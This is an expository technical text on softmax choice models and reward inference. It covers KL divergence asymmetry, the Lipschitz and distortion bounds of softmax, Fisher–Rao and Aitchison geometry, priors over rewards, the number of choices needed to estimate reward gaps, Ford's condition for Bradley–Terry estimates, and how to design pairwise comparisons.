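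Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?*, found an extreme case while studying how an observer tracks a hidden state that occasionally switches. They compared exact Bayesian updating with a simplified rule. Each produces a list of scores that softmax turns into probabilities. As switches become rarer, the gap between the two lists grows without limit for a suitable starting belief, but the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities goes to zero. This happens because both rules give the same state a growing lead, and softmax is least sensitive when one score is far ahead. With two states, when the exact rule gives log odds of 50, the simplified one gives about 46, and the divergence is below 10⁻¹⁹ nats. The researchers also proved that the average divergence vanishes for typical sequences of observations as switches become rarer and the sequences longer.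 Similarly, an inferred reward vector can predict choices almost perfectly and still be far from the true one.

### Which policy is the true one?

So far, the choices have come from the old policy π, with π′ as the rival. If they come from π′ instead, the exact formula becomes

KL(π′‖π) = β E′[Δ] − log E[exp(βΔ)],

where E′ is the average under π′. The two divergences add up to β(E′[Δ] − E[Δ]), which is β times the rise in the average of Δ as the policy moves from π to π′. In terms of the curvature along the path,

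KL(π‖π′) = ∫ (1 − t) c(t) dt and KL(π′‖π) = ∫ t c(t) dt.

Both integrals use the same curvatures, but KL(π‖π′) gives more weight to the curvatures near π, and KL(π′‖π) to those near π′. If the reward change is small, the curvature is almost constant along the path, so both integrals are close to ½ β² Var(Δ). At the next order, KL(π′‖π) exceeds KL(π‖π′) by about β³ E[X³]/6, the skewness correction from before. When action B gains 0.5, KL(π‖π′) is 0.0263 and KL(π′‖π) is 0.0279, a difference of 6%. When B gains 0.05, they differ by less than 1%.

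When the reward changes a lot, the two divergences can differ greatly. For example, suppose there are two actions, and the scaled gap between their rewards is either 0 or 10. If the chooser is really indifferent, the divergence is 4.31 nats per choice, because half of the choices are of the action that would be worse under a gap of 10, and each of those gives 9.3 nats of evidence against that gap. If the gap is really 10, almost every choice is of the better action. An indifferent chooser would also pick that action half the time, so each choice gives only about log 2, or 0.69 nats, of evidence against indifference. As the gap widens further, the first divergence grows without limit, by about half a nat per unit of gap, but the second never exceeds log 2.

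## Where does the map compress the space of policies, and by how much?

The map from rewards to policies compresses most strongly near deterministic policies, where one action has almost all the probability. The stretch factor at a reward vector is the Euclidean length of a tiny policy change divided by the Euclidean length of the reward change that produced it. This factor has an upper limit that holds everywhere, but if rewards are unbounded, it can be arbitrarily close to zero. This is true even if we ignore constant shifts, which add the same amount to every reward and never change the policy.

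### The greatest stretch

For a tiny reward change Δ, the policy change β(diag(π) − ππᵀ)Δ is at most β/2 times as long as Δ, because no eigenvalue of the matrix exceeds ½. A large change from r to r′ is a series of tiny changes along a straight line, each of which obeys this limit, and therefore

‖π − π′‖ ≤ (β/2) ‖r − r′‖.

Softmax is Lipschitz with constant β/2. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function*, proved the inequality with the larger constant β. They bounded β times the variance of Δ under the policy by dropping the squared mean from the variance, which is simple but loosens the bound. Nair showed that β/2 also works for a family of other ways to measure length.

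One of these measures is the largest change in any single entry. In row a of diag(π) − ππᵀ, the diagonal entry is π(a)(1 − π(a)), and the absolute values of the other entries sum to the same amount. The total is 2π(a)(1 − π(a)), which is at most ½. So at β = 1, if no reward changes by more than 0.1, no probability changes by more than 0.05.

Nair also measured the ratio of output change to input change in working systems by making small random changes to the scores they feed into softmax. In GPT-2, an early language model that uses softmax to weight the words it has read, the largest ratio was 0.4999, against a limit of 0.5. For an agent that balances a pole on a cart by pushing left or right, the average ratio at β = 4 was 1.9996, against a limit of 2. An average this close to the limit means that the agent's two scores were nearly tied in most situations, which is unsurprising because Nair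 set its parameters at random.

The upper limit prevents a small error in the rewards from causing a large error in the policy, but very different rewards can still produce nearly the same policy. At β = 1, for example, reward gaps of 20 and 40 lead to probabilities that differ by only two parts in a billion.

### The ratio of greatest to least stretch

If the rewards are bounded, so is the compression. Suppose there are two actions with rewards between −R and R, so that the gap d lies between −2R and 2R. The first action has probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), and the slope of p with respect to d is

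β p(1 − p) = β / (4 cosh²(βd/2)),

where cosh u is the average of exp(u) and exp(−u). The slope is steepest at d = 0, where cosh is 1, and flattest at d = ±2R. Dividing the steepest slope by the flattest gives cosh²(βR), which is the distortion ratio for two actions.

| βR | Probability of the better action at the largest gap | Greatest stretch divided by least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 2.4 |
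| 2 | 0.982 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 5,500 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 120 million |

Once βR is above about 2, each further unit of βR multiplies the ratio by about 7.4. The same ratio applies to the KL divergence that a small, fixed change in the gap produces, because that divergence is also proportional to p(1 − p). The last row describes hardly any real chooser, because it assumes one who takes the worse action only twice in a billion choices at the largest gap.

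More actions can make the distortion worse. Suppose ten actions have scaled rewards between −5 and 5. If two rewards are 5 and the other eight are −5, the largest eigenvalue of diag(π) − ππᵀ is 0.4999. If nine are 5 and one is −5, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is 0.0000056, in the direction that raises the lowest reward and lowers the others. The ratio between these eigenvalues is about 89,000, or 16 times the ratio for two actions with the same reward range.

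For any number of actions, we can compare two policies by the smallest factor C such that the variance of every reward change under the first policy is at most C times its variance under the second. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses this factor to study how much the choices made under one policy reveal about another. If no action's scaled reward differs by more than k between the two policies, C is at most exp(2k). This is because measuring squared deviations from the second policy's mean instead of the first's can only increase their average under the first policy. That average is at most exp(2k) times the variance under the second policy, since no action is more than exp(2k) times as likely under the first policy as under the second.

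Kim and colleagues also show that the exponential growth allowed by the bound does occur. Their example has n actions with separate rewards and a first policy that is close to uniform. Among second policies whose scaled rewards lie within Euclidean distance k of the first's, the worst factor grows like exp(√2 k)/n, as long as n grows no faster than a power of k. They note that C can be much smaller in other cases, possibly growing only as a power of k.

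### Fisher–Rao distance

A change in probability from 0.98 to 0.99 is easier to detect from choices than a change from 0.50 to 0.51, but Euclidean distance is the same for both. Fisher–Rao distance accounts for the difference. Under it, the length of a tiny step is β times the standard deviation of the reward change Δ under the current policy, so the KL divergence of the step is half its squared length. The Fisher–Rao distance between two policies is the length of the shortest path between them.

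For two actions, let x be the scaled gap. A tiny step dx has length √(p(1 − p)) dx = dx/(2 cosh(x/2)), and adding up these lengths from a gap of 0 to a gap of x gives

distance = arcsin(tanh(x/2)).

As the gap x grows without limit, the distance approaches 1.571, a quarter turn in radians. The complete line of two-action policies, from certainty of one action to certainty of the other, is therefore π long (the number 3.14, not a policy). The gap can range from minus infinity to infinity, but moderate gaps cover most of this finite length.

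| Central share of the line | Scaled gaps | Probability of the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.76 to 1.76 | 0.146 to 0.854 |
| 90% | −5.08 to 5.08 | 0.006 to 0.994 |
| 99% | −9.69 to 9.69 | 0.00006 to 0.99994 |

Widening the gap from 0 to 1 moves the policy by 0.480. Widening it from 10 to 11 moves the policy by 0.0053, and widening it from 10 to infinity moves it by 0.0135. All the policies with gaps above 10 therefore fit into a segment about one thirty-sixth as long as the segment for gaps between 0 and 1.

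If we measure policy change by Fisher–Rao distance, the ratio of greatest to least stretch for two actions is cosh(βR) instead of cosh²(βR), because the length of a step depends on the square root of p(1 − p). At βR = 5, the ratio is 74 rather than 5,500. Anyone reporting a figure for the distortion therefore needs to say how they measured the policy change.

### Policies as part of a sphere

With more actions, Fisher–Rao distance can be pictured on a sphere of radius 2. A policy's coordinates are twice the square roots of its action probabilities. Their squares add up to 4, so the policy is a point on the sphere, in the part where no coordinate is negative.

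Fisher–Rao length is ordinary length on this sphere. When the rewards change by a tiny Δ, π(a) changes by βπ(a)(Δ(a) − E[Δ]), so 2√π(a) changes by β√π(a)(Δ(a) − E[Δ]). The squares of these changes add up to β² Var(Δ), which is the squared Fisher–Rao length of the step. Shortest paths on a sphere follow great circles, and so the distance between any two policies is

2 arccos Σ √(π(a) π′(a)).

Two-action policies form a quarter of a circle, and three-action policies form an eighth of a sphere. The corners are the deterministic policies, and the edges are the policies that give some action zero probability. Any two corners are 3.14 apart, which is the largest distance between any two policies, regardless of the number of actions. The uniform policy over three actions is 1.91 from each corner.

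A policy near an edge has little room to move towards it. In the earlier example with three actions, A, B and C had scaled rewards of 0, −1 and −5, and the chooser took C about once in 200 choices. The policy lies 0.14 from the edge where C has zero probability. Lowering C's reward from −5 to minus infinity moves the policy by 0.14, while raising B's reward by 0.5 moves it by 0.23. The edge doesn't limit the second change, which runs roughly parallel to it and trades probability between A and B.

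### A geometry that keeps reward distances

The compression depends on how we measure the distance between policies, and the Aitchison distance removes it. The statistician John Aitchison developed this measure in the 1980s for data that consist of proportions, such as the mineral content of rocks. To compute it, we take the logarithm of each probability in a policy and subtract the average of that policy's logarithms. The Aitchison distance between two policies is the Euclidean distance between the resulting lists.

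For a softmax policy, log π(a) is β r(a) minus a constant that is the same for every action. Subtracting the average of log π over actions removes that constant and leaves β times the centred reward, which is r(a) minus the average reward. The Aitchison distance between two policies is therefore β times the Euclidean distance between their centred reward vectors. This factor is the same everywhere, so there is no distortion.

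But Aitchison distance is a poor guide to how different two policies look. Moving the better action's probability from 0.5 to 0.731 covers a distance of 0.71, and so does moving it from 0.99995 to 0.99998. A deterministic policy is infinitely far from every policy that gives all actions some probability. If an analyst estimates probabilities by counting choices and one action never appears in the sample, its estimated probability is zero, so the estimated policy is also infinitely far from those policies.

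Fisher–Rao distance is useful for judging whether an observer could tell two policies apart, while Aitchison distance is useful for judging how far apart their rewards are. Reward inference needs both because it uses evidence about the policy to estimate the reward.

### How volume shrinks

The stretch factor describes one direction at a time. To see what happens to a whole region of rewards, fix the last action's reward at zero, so that the other n − 1 scaled rewards determine the policy. The first n − 1 probabilities identify the policy, since all n add up to one. A tiny region of scaled rewards with volume v then becomes a region of policies with volume

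v × π(1) × π(2) × … × π(n).

The volume factor is the determinant of diag(π) − ππᵀ with the last row and column removed. By the matrix determinant lemma, it equals the product of the first n − 1 probabilities times one minus their sum. One minus their sum is the last probability, so the factor is the product of all n probabilities. For unscaled rewards, it is also multiplied by βⁿ⁻¹.

The volume factor is the product of the action probabilities. For two actions, this is p(1 − p), as before. For three, its maximum is 1/27 (0.037), at the uniform policy. At the policy for A, B and C it is 0.00095, about 39 times smaller. Each rare action makes the factor smaller still, because it contributes a small number to the product. For the policy (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the factor is 378 times smaller than at the uniform policy. Fisher–Rao volume shrinks less, because its factor is the square root of the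 product.

### What a prior over rewards implies about behaviour

Bayesian inference of rewards starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about the rewards before any choices are seen. A prior over rewards also determines a prior over policies, whose density is the density over rewards divided by the volume factor. Probability therefore becomes more concentrated where the map squeezes a large region of rewards into a small region of policies.

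Using a flat prior over rewards to express ignorance, with equal density on all reward values, gives policies a density proportional to 1/(π(1) × … × π(n)), which grows without limit near every edge. The total is infinite, so in practice one has to cut the prior off somewhere, and the cut-off largely determines the result. If the scaled gap between two actions is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10, there is a 54% probability that the chooser takes one of them over 99% of the time. With limits of −100 and 100, that probability is 95%.

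The prior can instead be uniform over policies. Its density over scaled rewards is then proportional to the product of the action probabilities, so it is much higher where the gaps between rewards are small. Because a prior that is uniform over policies is not uniform over scaled rewards, and vice versa, neither choice is neutral.

Jeffreys' prior avoids this dependence on the description. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed making the prior density proportional to Fisher–Rao volume, which is the same whether one describes the chooser by rewards or by probabilities. This prior is uniform on the sphere. Over policies, its density is proportional to 1/√(π(1) × … × π(n)), which is the Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to ½. With two actions, the prior probability that the policy chooses one of them more than 99% of the time is 12.8%. With three, it is only 1.5%, because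 the regions near the corners of an eighth of a sphere make up a smaller share of its area than the regions near the ends of a quarter circle make up of its length.

Jeffreys' prior also fits well with Luce's axiom. If one action is removed from a menu of three and softmax redistributes its probability, the implied prior for the remaining two is exactly Jeffreys' prior for a menu of two. But this holds only when each prior is for choices from a single menu. If the observer plans to show the chooser a mixture of menus, Fisher–Rao volume depends on the mixture, and so the prior does too. This is a drawback for anyone who thinks beliefs about a person's tastes shouldn't depend on which questions the person will be asked.

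Many people give each reward an independent Gaussian prior. With two actions, β = 1 and a standard deviation of σ for each reward, the gap between the rewards has a standard deviation of √2 σ. The policy gives one action a probability above 99% when this gap exceeds log 99, or about 4.6, in either direction. The table compares four values of σ with two of the priors above.

| Prior for two actions, β = 1 | Chance that the favourite's probability exceeds 99% | Median probability of the favourite |
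|---|---|---|
| Gaussian rewards, σ = 1 | 0.1% | 0.722 |
| Gaussian rewards, σ = 2 | 10% | 0.871 |
| Gaussian rewards, σ = 5 | 52% | 0.992 |
| Gaussian rewards, σ = 10 | 75% | 0.9999 |
| Uniform over policies | 2% | 0.750 |
| Jeffreys' prior | 12.8% | 0.854 |

With a standard deviation of 1, a 99% favourite almost never occurs. With a standard deviation of 10, it occurs about three times in four, so an analyst who chooses 10 to seem open-minded has in effect assumed that the chooser is probably almost deterministic. The implied prior density over p has a single peak at one half for standard deviations up to exactly 1. Above 1, it has two peaks, which move towards 0 and 1 as the standard deviation grows.

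Raising β from 1 to 10 has the same effect as raising σ from 1 to 10, so one can infer little about behaviour from σ without also knowing β. A simple way to check a prior is to draw rewards from it, convert them to policies, and see whether those policies look plausible.

### Slow learning in softmax coordinates

The same compression slows programs that learn a softmax policy by gradient ascent. Such a program keeps a score for each action, applies softmax with β = 1, and repeatedly moves the scores in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The gradient for an action is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average, so the gradient almost vanishes near every deterministic policy, including bad ones. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* gives an example with rewards 5, 4 and 4 and the policy (2ε, ½ − 2ε, ½). For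 small ε, expected reward is almost 1 below the best possible, yet the gradient's length is at most 3ε. The paper proves that after t steps the shortfall is at most proportional to 1/(c²t), where c is the best action's lowest probability during training, and that no rate faster than 1/t is possible. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls the slow convergence "damping" and the sensitivity to the starting point a "gravity well". The natural gradient corrects for the compression by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, ignoring constant shifts of the scores. This cancels the action probabilities, so each score rises in proportion to its action's reward, up to a shared constant. For two actions with rewards 1 and 0, starting from even odds with a small step size η, ordinary gradient ascent takes about 54/η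 steps to give the better action a probability of 99% and 506/η to reach 99.9%, while the natural gradient takes about 4.6/η and 6.9/η.

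## How many choices must be observed to recover a reward?

The number of choices needed to estimate a reward gap between two actions depends mainly on how often the chooser takes the less common one. A few hundred lunches can be enough to estimate the gap between two dishes that a diner orders often, but estimating the gap between a frequent order and a dish the diner almost never orders can take tens of thousands. The calculations below assume the best case, in which the choices are independent, the chooser follows the softmax rule exactly, and the observer knows β (a wrong β would rescale all the estimated gaps from a menu by the same factor).

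### The smallest possible error

Suppose an observer sees n choices from one menu and wants to estimate r(a) − r(b). The Cramér–Rao bound is a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimators, meaning those that are right on average over repeated samples. For a reward gap it gives

variance ≥ (1/π(a) + 1/π(b)) / (nβ²).

The bound follows from the variance formula for small reward changes. If a reward change Δ widens the gap between a and b by ε, each choice gives about ½β² Var(Δ) nats of evidence about whether the change has happened. The Cramér–Rao argument then implies that no unbiased estimate of the gap from n choices can have a variance below ε²/(nβ² Var(Δ)). This holds for every such Δ, so the Δ with the least variance gives the strictest limit.

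That change raises a's reward by επ(b)/(π(a) + π(b)), lowers b's by επ(a)/(π(a) + π(b)), and leaves the other rewards unchanged. It has mean zero and variance ε²π(a)π(b)/(π(a) + π(b)) under π. Dividing ε² by this variance gives 1/π(a) + 1/π(b).

Let N(a) and N(b) be the numbers of times the chooser took each action. The natural estimate of the gap is (1/β) log(N(a)/N(b)). A count that averages m fluctuates by about √m, which is a proportional change of about 1/√m, so its logarithm has a variance of about 1/m. The two log counts therefore contribute about 1/(nπ(a)) and 1/(nπ(b)) to the variance of log(N(a)/N(b)). The counts are not quite independent, because they come from the same n choices, but correcting for this cancels the small error in treating each variance as 1/m. Dividing the total by β² gives the variance of the estimated gap, which matches the Cramér–Rao bound in large samples.

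The estimated reward gap between a and b has a standard error of about √(1/N(a) + 1/N(b))/β, where N(a) and N(b) are the number of times each was chosen. If b is much rarer than a, the error depends almost entirely on N(b), and estimating β times the gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100 choices of b.

In the earlier example, the chooser takes actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005 at β = 1. The observer needs 511 choices to estimate the reward gap between A and B with a standard error of 0.1. Estimating the gap between A and C with the same standard error takes about 20,500 choices, because the chooser takes C only once in 204 choices on average.

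### Two tests

Sometimes the observer has only two hypotheses to tell apart. With evidence accumulating at the rate of the KL divergence, the number of choices needed is roughly

n ≈ log(1/error) / KL.

At an error of 5%, log(1/error) is 3.0 nats, or a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1.

If the chooser is indifferent between two actions and the rival hypothesis is a scaled gap of 1, the divergence is 0.120 nats, as found earlier, and the observer needs about 25 choices to tell them apart. If the true scaled gap is 10 and the rival is 11, the divergence is 0.0000167 nats, and the observer needs about 180,000 choices. The observer can distinguish these two gaps only by how often the worse action appears, which in 180,000 choices should be about eight times if the gap is 10 and about three times if it is 11.

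These are order-of-magnitude figures. They assume that the evidence grows steadily, but it fluctuates. A test that keeps both kinds of error at or below 5% needs about 50 choices in the first case and 400,000 in the second. If the true gap is 11 and the rival is 10, the formula gives about 250,000 choices instead of 180,000. These differences don't change the comparison much, since the second case still needs thousands of times as many choices as the first.

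### The most informative β

An observer can sometimes influence β. For example, giving people less time to decide may make their choices noisier, and someone who samples from a program can often set its temperature. Which β is best for learning the reward gap between two actions?

Let g be the true gap, x = βg the scaled gap and p the probability of the better action. With two actions, 1/π(a) + 1/π(b) equals 1/(p(1 − p)), so the standard error as a fraction of the gap is at least

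1 / √(n x² p(1 − p)).

For a fixed gap, x²p(1 − p) is proportional to β²p(1 − p), the sensitivity shown earlier to peak at about β = 2.4 for a gap of 1. Setting the derivative of x²p(1 − p) with respect to x to zero gives (x/2) tanh(x/2) = 1, so x = 2.40. At this value, the chooser takes the better action 92% of the time.

| Scaled gap | Probability of the better action | Choices for a 10% standard error |
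|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 40,100 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 509 |
| 2.4 | 0.917 | 228 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 602 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,028 |

The peak is fairly broad, since any scaled gap between about 1.1 and 4.5 needs at most twice the minimum number of choices. A rough guess at the gap is therefore enough to set β sensibly. On a menu with several actions, though, no single β suits every pair if the gaps differ widely. If one pair's gap is 100 times another's, at least one of the two scaled gaps must be far from the peak.

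If β is fixed and the observer instead chooses which pair to ask about, the best pair for a given absolute error is one whose options have equal rewards, because p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½.

It also changes if the questions vary. Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, studied a chooser whose scaled gap on each question is β times a weighted sum of d randomly drawn features. The weights form a vector of length 1, and the observer wants to find its direction to within a distance ε. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of choices needed is

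- d/(β²ε²) when β is below about 1,
- d/(βε²) when β is between about 1 and 1/ε,
- d/ε when β is above about 1/ε.

In this setting, a more consistent chooser never makes the task harder. When β is large, most questions have an obvious answer, but roughly 1/β of them are still close calls. Each close call provides information about the direction in proportion to β², so the total information grows in proportion to β. Once β exceeds 1/ε, the chooser is nearly deterministic at the required resolution, and each answer only shows which side of a boundary the weights lie on.

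Hsu and Mazumdar fix the length of the weight vector, so their observer doesn't have to learn the size of the reward gaps. If the observer must learn the length too, the number of choices needed grows only in proportion to β, because some choices are still between options with nearly equal rewards. At β = 10, estimating the length with a 10% standard error takes about 800 choices. An observer who can only repeat one question with a scaled gap of 10 needs 22,000 for the same precision.

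In the limit of infinite β, repeating a question adds no information. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, by Jeon, Milli and Dragan, treats many kinds of human feedback to robots as softmax choices from a menu. It reduces a perfectly rational choice to a set of inequalities between rewards, and a single answer is enough to establish them.

### Actions that nobody chooses

The figure of 22,000 choices for a scaled gap of 10 is too low. In that many choices, the worse action appears once on average and has a 37% chance of never appearing.

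If an action never appears in the observed choices, the log-count formula fails. The policy that makes those choices most likely gives the missing action a probability of zero, which would require a reward of minus infinity. No finite reward is best, because lowering the action's reward always makes the data slightly more likely. Statisticians therefore say that the maximum-likelihood estimate, the reward vector that makes the data most likely, doesn't exist.

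Because the estimate can be infinite, the Cramér–Rao bound is also reliable only for large samples, in which both actions have been chosen at least a dozen times or so. With two actions and n choices, the average of any finite estimate is a polynomial in p, which stays finite as p approaches 1. The reward gap grows without limit, so no unbiased estimator of it exists for any fixed n.

If an action has never appeared in n choices, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, if an observer sees 1,000 choices between two actions and the same one is chosen every time, the scaled gap is probably above 5.8, but the data give no upper limit.

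A prior that gives little weight to very large reward gaps keeps the estimate finite, because Bayesian inference multiplies the prior density of each reward vector by the probability of the observed choices. However, the prior then largely determines the estimate. For two actions at β = 1, the table shows the scaled gap at which the posterior density peaks under several priors from the previous section.

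| Prior | Better action taken 100 times out of 100 | Better action taken 90 times out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat over scaled gaps | infinite | 2.20 |
| Gaussian rewards, σ = 1 | 3.9 | 2.09 |
| Gaussian rewards, σ = 2 | 5.1 | 2.17 |
| Gaussian rewards, σ = 10 | 7.8 | 2.20 |
| Uniform over policies | 4.6 | 2.11 |
| Jeffreys' prior | 5.3 | 2.15 |

When the worse action has turned up ten times, the priors give estimates within about 5% of each other. When it has never turned up, the finite estimates range from 3.9 to 7.8, which implies a fifty-fold difference in how often the chooser would take the worse action. More data of the same kind doesn't narrow the gap. After 10,000 choices of the better action in a row, the estimates are 7.8 for σ = 1 and 12.0 for σ = 10, slightly further apart than before.

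For a single pair, Jeffreys' prior amounts to adding half an observation to each count. The uniform prior over policies is Jeffreys' prior squared, so it adds a whole observation to each. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis, 2018) shows that multiplying the likelihood by Jeffreys' prior, or by any positive power of it, gives finite estimates for a broad class of models that includes logistic regression. The prior also pulls the estimated probabilities towards one half. A finite estimate is convenient, but a reader who sees only a reported gap of 5.3 can't tell that the worse action never appeared.

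Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, asks which priors are fair for rating sports teams from their results. He wants the prior to treat all teams alike, treat winning and losing symmetrically, integrate to a finite value, and give the same predictions for the remaining teams if one is left out. Independent Gaussian priors on the rewards meet all four conditions, as does a family of logistic-shaped priors. Each still has a free parameter for the spread, so the conditions don't determine how large an estimate an undefeated team should get.

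### Ford's condition

When every menu has two items, the softmax rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use for taste tests, chess ratings and preference surveys. When many items are compared in pairs, an item can have both wins and losses and still have no finite reward estimate.

Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two dishes from a set of two soups and two cakes. They sometimes choose each soup over the other, and each cake over the other, but they always choose a soup over a cake. Raising the rewards of both soups together then always improves the fit to the data. The best-fitting reward gap is therefore finite between the two soups and between the two cakes, but infinite between the soups and the cakes.

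In 1957, L. R. Ford gave the necessary and sufficient condition for a unique finite estimate, once a convention fixes the additive constant. Ernst Zermelo had studied the same problem in 1929. As Bong and Rinaldo (2021) state the condition in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, however one splits the items into two non-empty groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. Equivalently, if one draws an arrow from i to j whenever i has ever beaten j, it must be possible to follow arrows from any item to any other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes this condition as strong connectivity.

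Using a flat prior on the rewards doesn't remove the need for Ford's condition. Whelan notes that the resulting posterior has a finite total only when the condition holds. If it fails, one can still use part of the data. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler and Whelan describe a graph-theoretic procedure for analysing a complete set of comparisons even when some estimates are infinite.

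How many comparisons make the condition likely to hold? One sufficient event is that every compared pair shows both outcomes at least once and the compared pairs link all the items together. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) bounds the probability that some pair fails to show both outcomes. With d items, a largest scaled gap of G and at least L comparisons of each pair, it is at most

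d(d − 1) (1 / (1 + exp(−G)))^L.

For ten items, keeping this below 5% takes 24 comparisons of each pair if G is 1 and about 1,120 if G is 5. The event is much stronger than Ford's condition, which can hold even if the best item never loses to the worst, as long as a chain of upsets connects them.

Bong and Rinaldo give a less demanding test. If n times the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the average Fisher matrix per comparison is at least 2 log d, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√d. This guarantee is meant for large collections, since the bound is 2% for 10,000 items but 63% for ten.

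### Changing the menu

An observer who can choose the menu can learn about unpopular actions from fewer choices by removing the favourite. By Luce's axiom, the chooser then redistributes the favourite's probability over the other actions in proportion to their original probabilities, so each becomes 1/(1 − π(favourite)) times as likely. The variance bound for the reward gap between any two of them falls by the same factor.

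Suppose a diner orders the curry 99% of the time and two other dishes 0.5% of the time each. At β = 1, estimating the difference in reward between the two other dishes with a standard error of 0.1 takes 40,000 lunches when all three dishes are available, but only 400 when the curry has run out.

Removing the favourite gives no information about how far ahead it is. For that, the observer can use stepping stones. Suppose the scaled gap between the best and worst items is 10, and that items exist at intermediate values. Instead of comparing best with worst directly, the observer divides n comparisons equally among k neighbouring pairs, each with a gap of 10/k, and adds up the estimates. Each step has a variance of k/(n p(1 − p)), where p is now the probability of the better item in that pair, so the total variance is

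k² / (n p(1 − p)).

Estimating the whole gap with a standard error of 1 takes 228 comparisons using four steps of 2.5, against 22,000 using the direct comparison. The best step length is again close to 2.40, because if x is the step length, k²/(p(1 − p)) becomes 100/(x² p(1 − p)), which is the formula for the most informative β. The saving depends on the gaps adding up from step to step. The softmax rule guarantees that they do, but the gaps may not add up for real choosers.

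With many items, the observer must decide which pairs to compare and how often. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) represents this design as a graph, with a dot for each item and a line for each compared pair. The graph's Laplacian is a matrix L such that, for any vector v with one entry per item, vᵀLv is the average, over all comparisons, of the squared difference between the two items' entries. If all the rewards are equal, the Fisher matrix per comparison is β²L/4.

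A constant list v always gives zero, as with the Fisher matrix. The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, measures how well the comparisons connect the items, and it is small if few comparisons link one part of the collection to the rest. Shah and colleagues prove that if the maximum-likelihood estimate is kept within the permitted range of rewards, its expected squared error, summed over the d items, is at most a constant times d/(λ₂n). The constant depends on the noise and on the range. The eigenvalues of L add up to 2, so λ₂ is at most 2/(d − 1) and the bound is at best proportional to d²/n. A matching lower bound shows that no design can improve on that rate.

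The complete graph, which compares every pair equally often, reaches this rate. A star, in which one item is compared with each of the others, also reaches it, as do expanders, which are sparse graphs without bottlenecks. The path, in which each item is compared only with its neighbours in a line, and the barbell, in which a single pair links two thoroughly compared groups, do not. Their worst-case errors lie between multiples of d³/n and d⁴/n. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, the complete graph and the star had the smallest errors, and the path and the barbell had the largest. They recommend a sparse expander when the sample is small, because comparing every pair even once takes d(d − 1)/2 comparisons.

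The constants can be calculated exactly when all the rewards are equal. At β = 1 with ten items, the lower bound on the total variance is 162/n for the complete graph, 292/n for the star and 594/n for the path. With 100 items, the bound for the path is 34 times the bound for the complete graph.

Whether a path like the stepping stones works well depends on how far apart the rewards are. If they are nearly equal, every comparison is informative, and a path does worse than comparing all pairs because errors accumulate along it. A path does better when the rewards are spread out, because comparisons between distant items have nearly certain outcomes and so reveal little. For three equally good items, the total variance is 8/n if all three pairs are compared and 10.7/n for a path. If the scaled gaps between neighbours are 5, it is 596/n for all three pairs and 401/n for a path, because a third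 of the all-pairs comparisons are between the two items with a gap of 10.

The bounds of Shah and colleagues don't capture this effect because they put the design and the range of rewards into separate factors. Bong and Rinaldo combine them by weighting each pair in the Laplacian by its p(1 − p). They consider d items with scaled rewards evenly spaced from −B to B, where the observer compares only items within W places of each other in the ranking. The earlier bound on the error contains a factor of exp(4B), and theirs contains exp(4BW/d). If B is 5 and W is a fifth of d, the factor falls from about 500 million to 55. Both are upper bounds with unknown constants, so the ratio of these factors doesn't measure the actual improvement. But in their simulations with 100 items, the error grew with B at about the same rate as their bound and much more slowly than the earlier one.

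Designs that compare neighbours require knowing roughly how the items rank. Bong and Rinaldo suggest that such designs arise when the observer uses the latest estimates to pick each comparison, as matchmaking systems for online games do, though their theory covers only designs fixed in advance. A reasonable procedure would start with an expander and then move comparisons towards close pairs. People who collect comparisons for training language models also have to decide which pairs to compare.

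### Larger menus and other signals

Shah and colleagues show that letting people pick the best of m items, for a fixed m, changes the constant in the error but not the rate d²/n. With ten equally good items, choosing from all ten gives a total variance of 90/n, against 162/n for pairs. The gain stays below a factor of two however many equal items there are. If one item is a clear favourite, most choices from a large menu will be that item and will reveal little about the others.

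They also compared choices with numerical ratings and found that the error shrinks at the same rate with both, even though a choice conveys at most one bit. Which gives the smaller error depends on how noisy people are at each task.

How much a choice reveals also depends on what the options have in common. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a room with a rug. Its owner is shown one route over the rug and one around it, and picks the second. The choice is evidence that the owner dislikes having the robot on the rug, but not that the owner wants it to reach the goal, because both routes end there. Raising the reward for reaching the goal adds the same constant to both options, which leaves their softmax probabilities unchanged.

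The menu is explicit in this example, but in others the observer has to guess it. When the owner switches the robot off, Jeon and colleagues take the menu to be stopping the robot or letting it continue. For a demonstration, they take it to be every route the person could have shown. The observer doesn't have to list the options in a large implicit menu, but Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing the menu wrong may lead to worse inferences.

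Response times can provide information about the reward gap that the choices do not. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a model in which a person accumulates noisy evidence for one option or the other and decides when the total reaches a fixed threshold in either direction. Taken alone, the choices follow the softmax rule. Evidence builds up faster when the reward gap is wider, and when the gap is large, the average decision time is inversely proportional to it. The average time therefore keeps falling as the gap widens, even when the choice is already almost certain.

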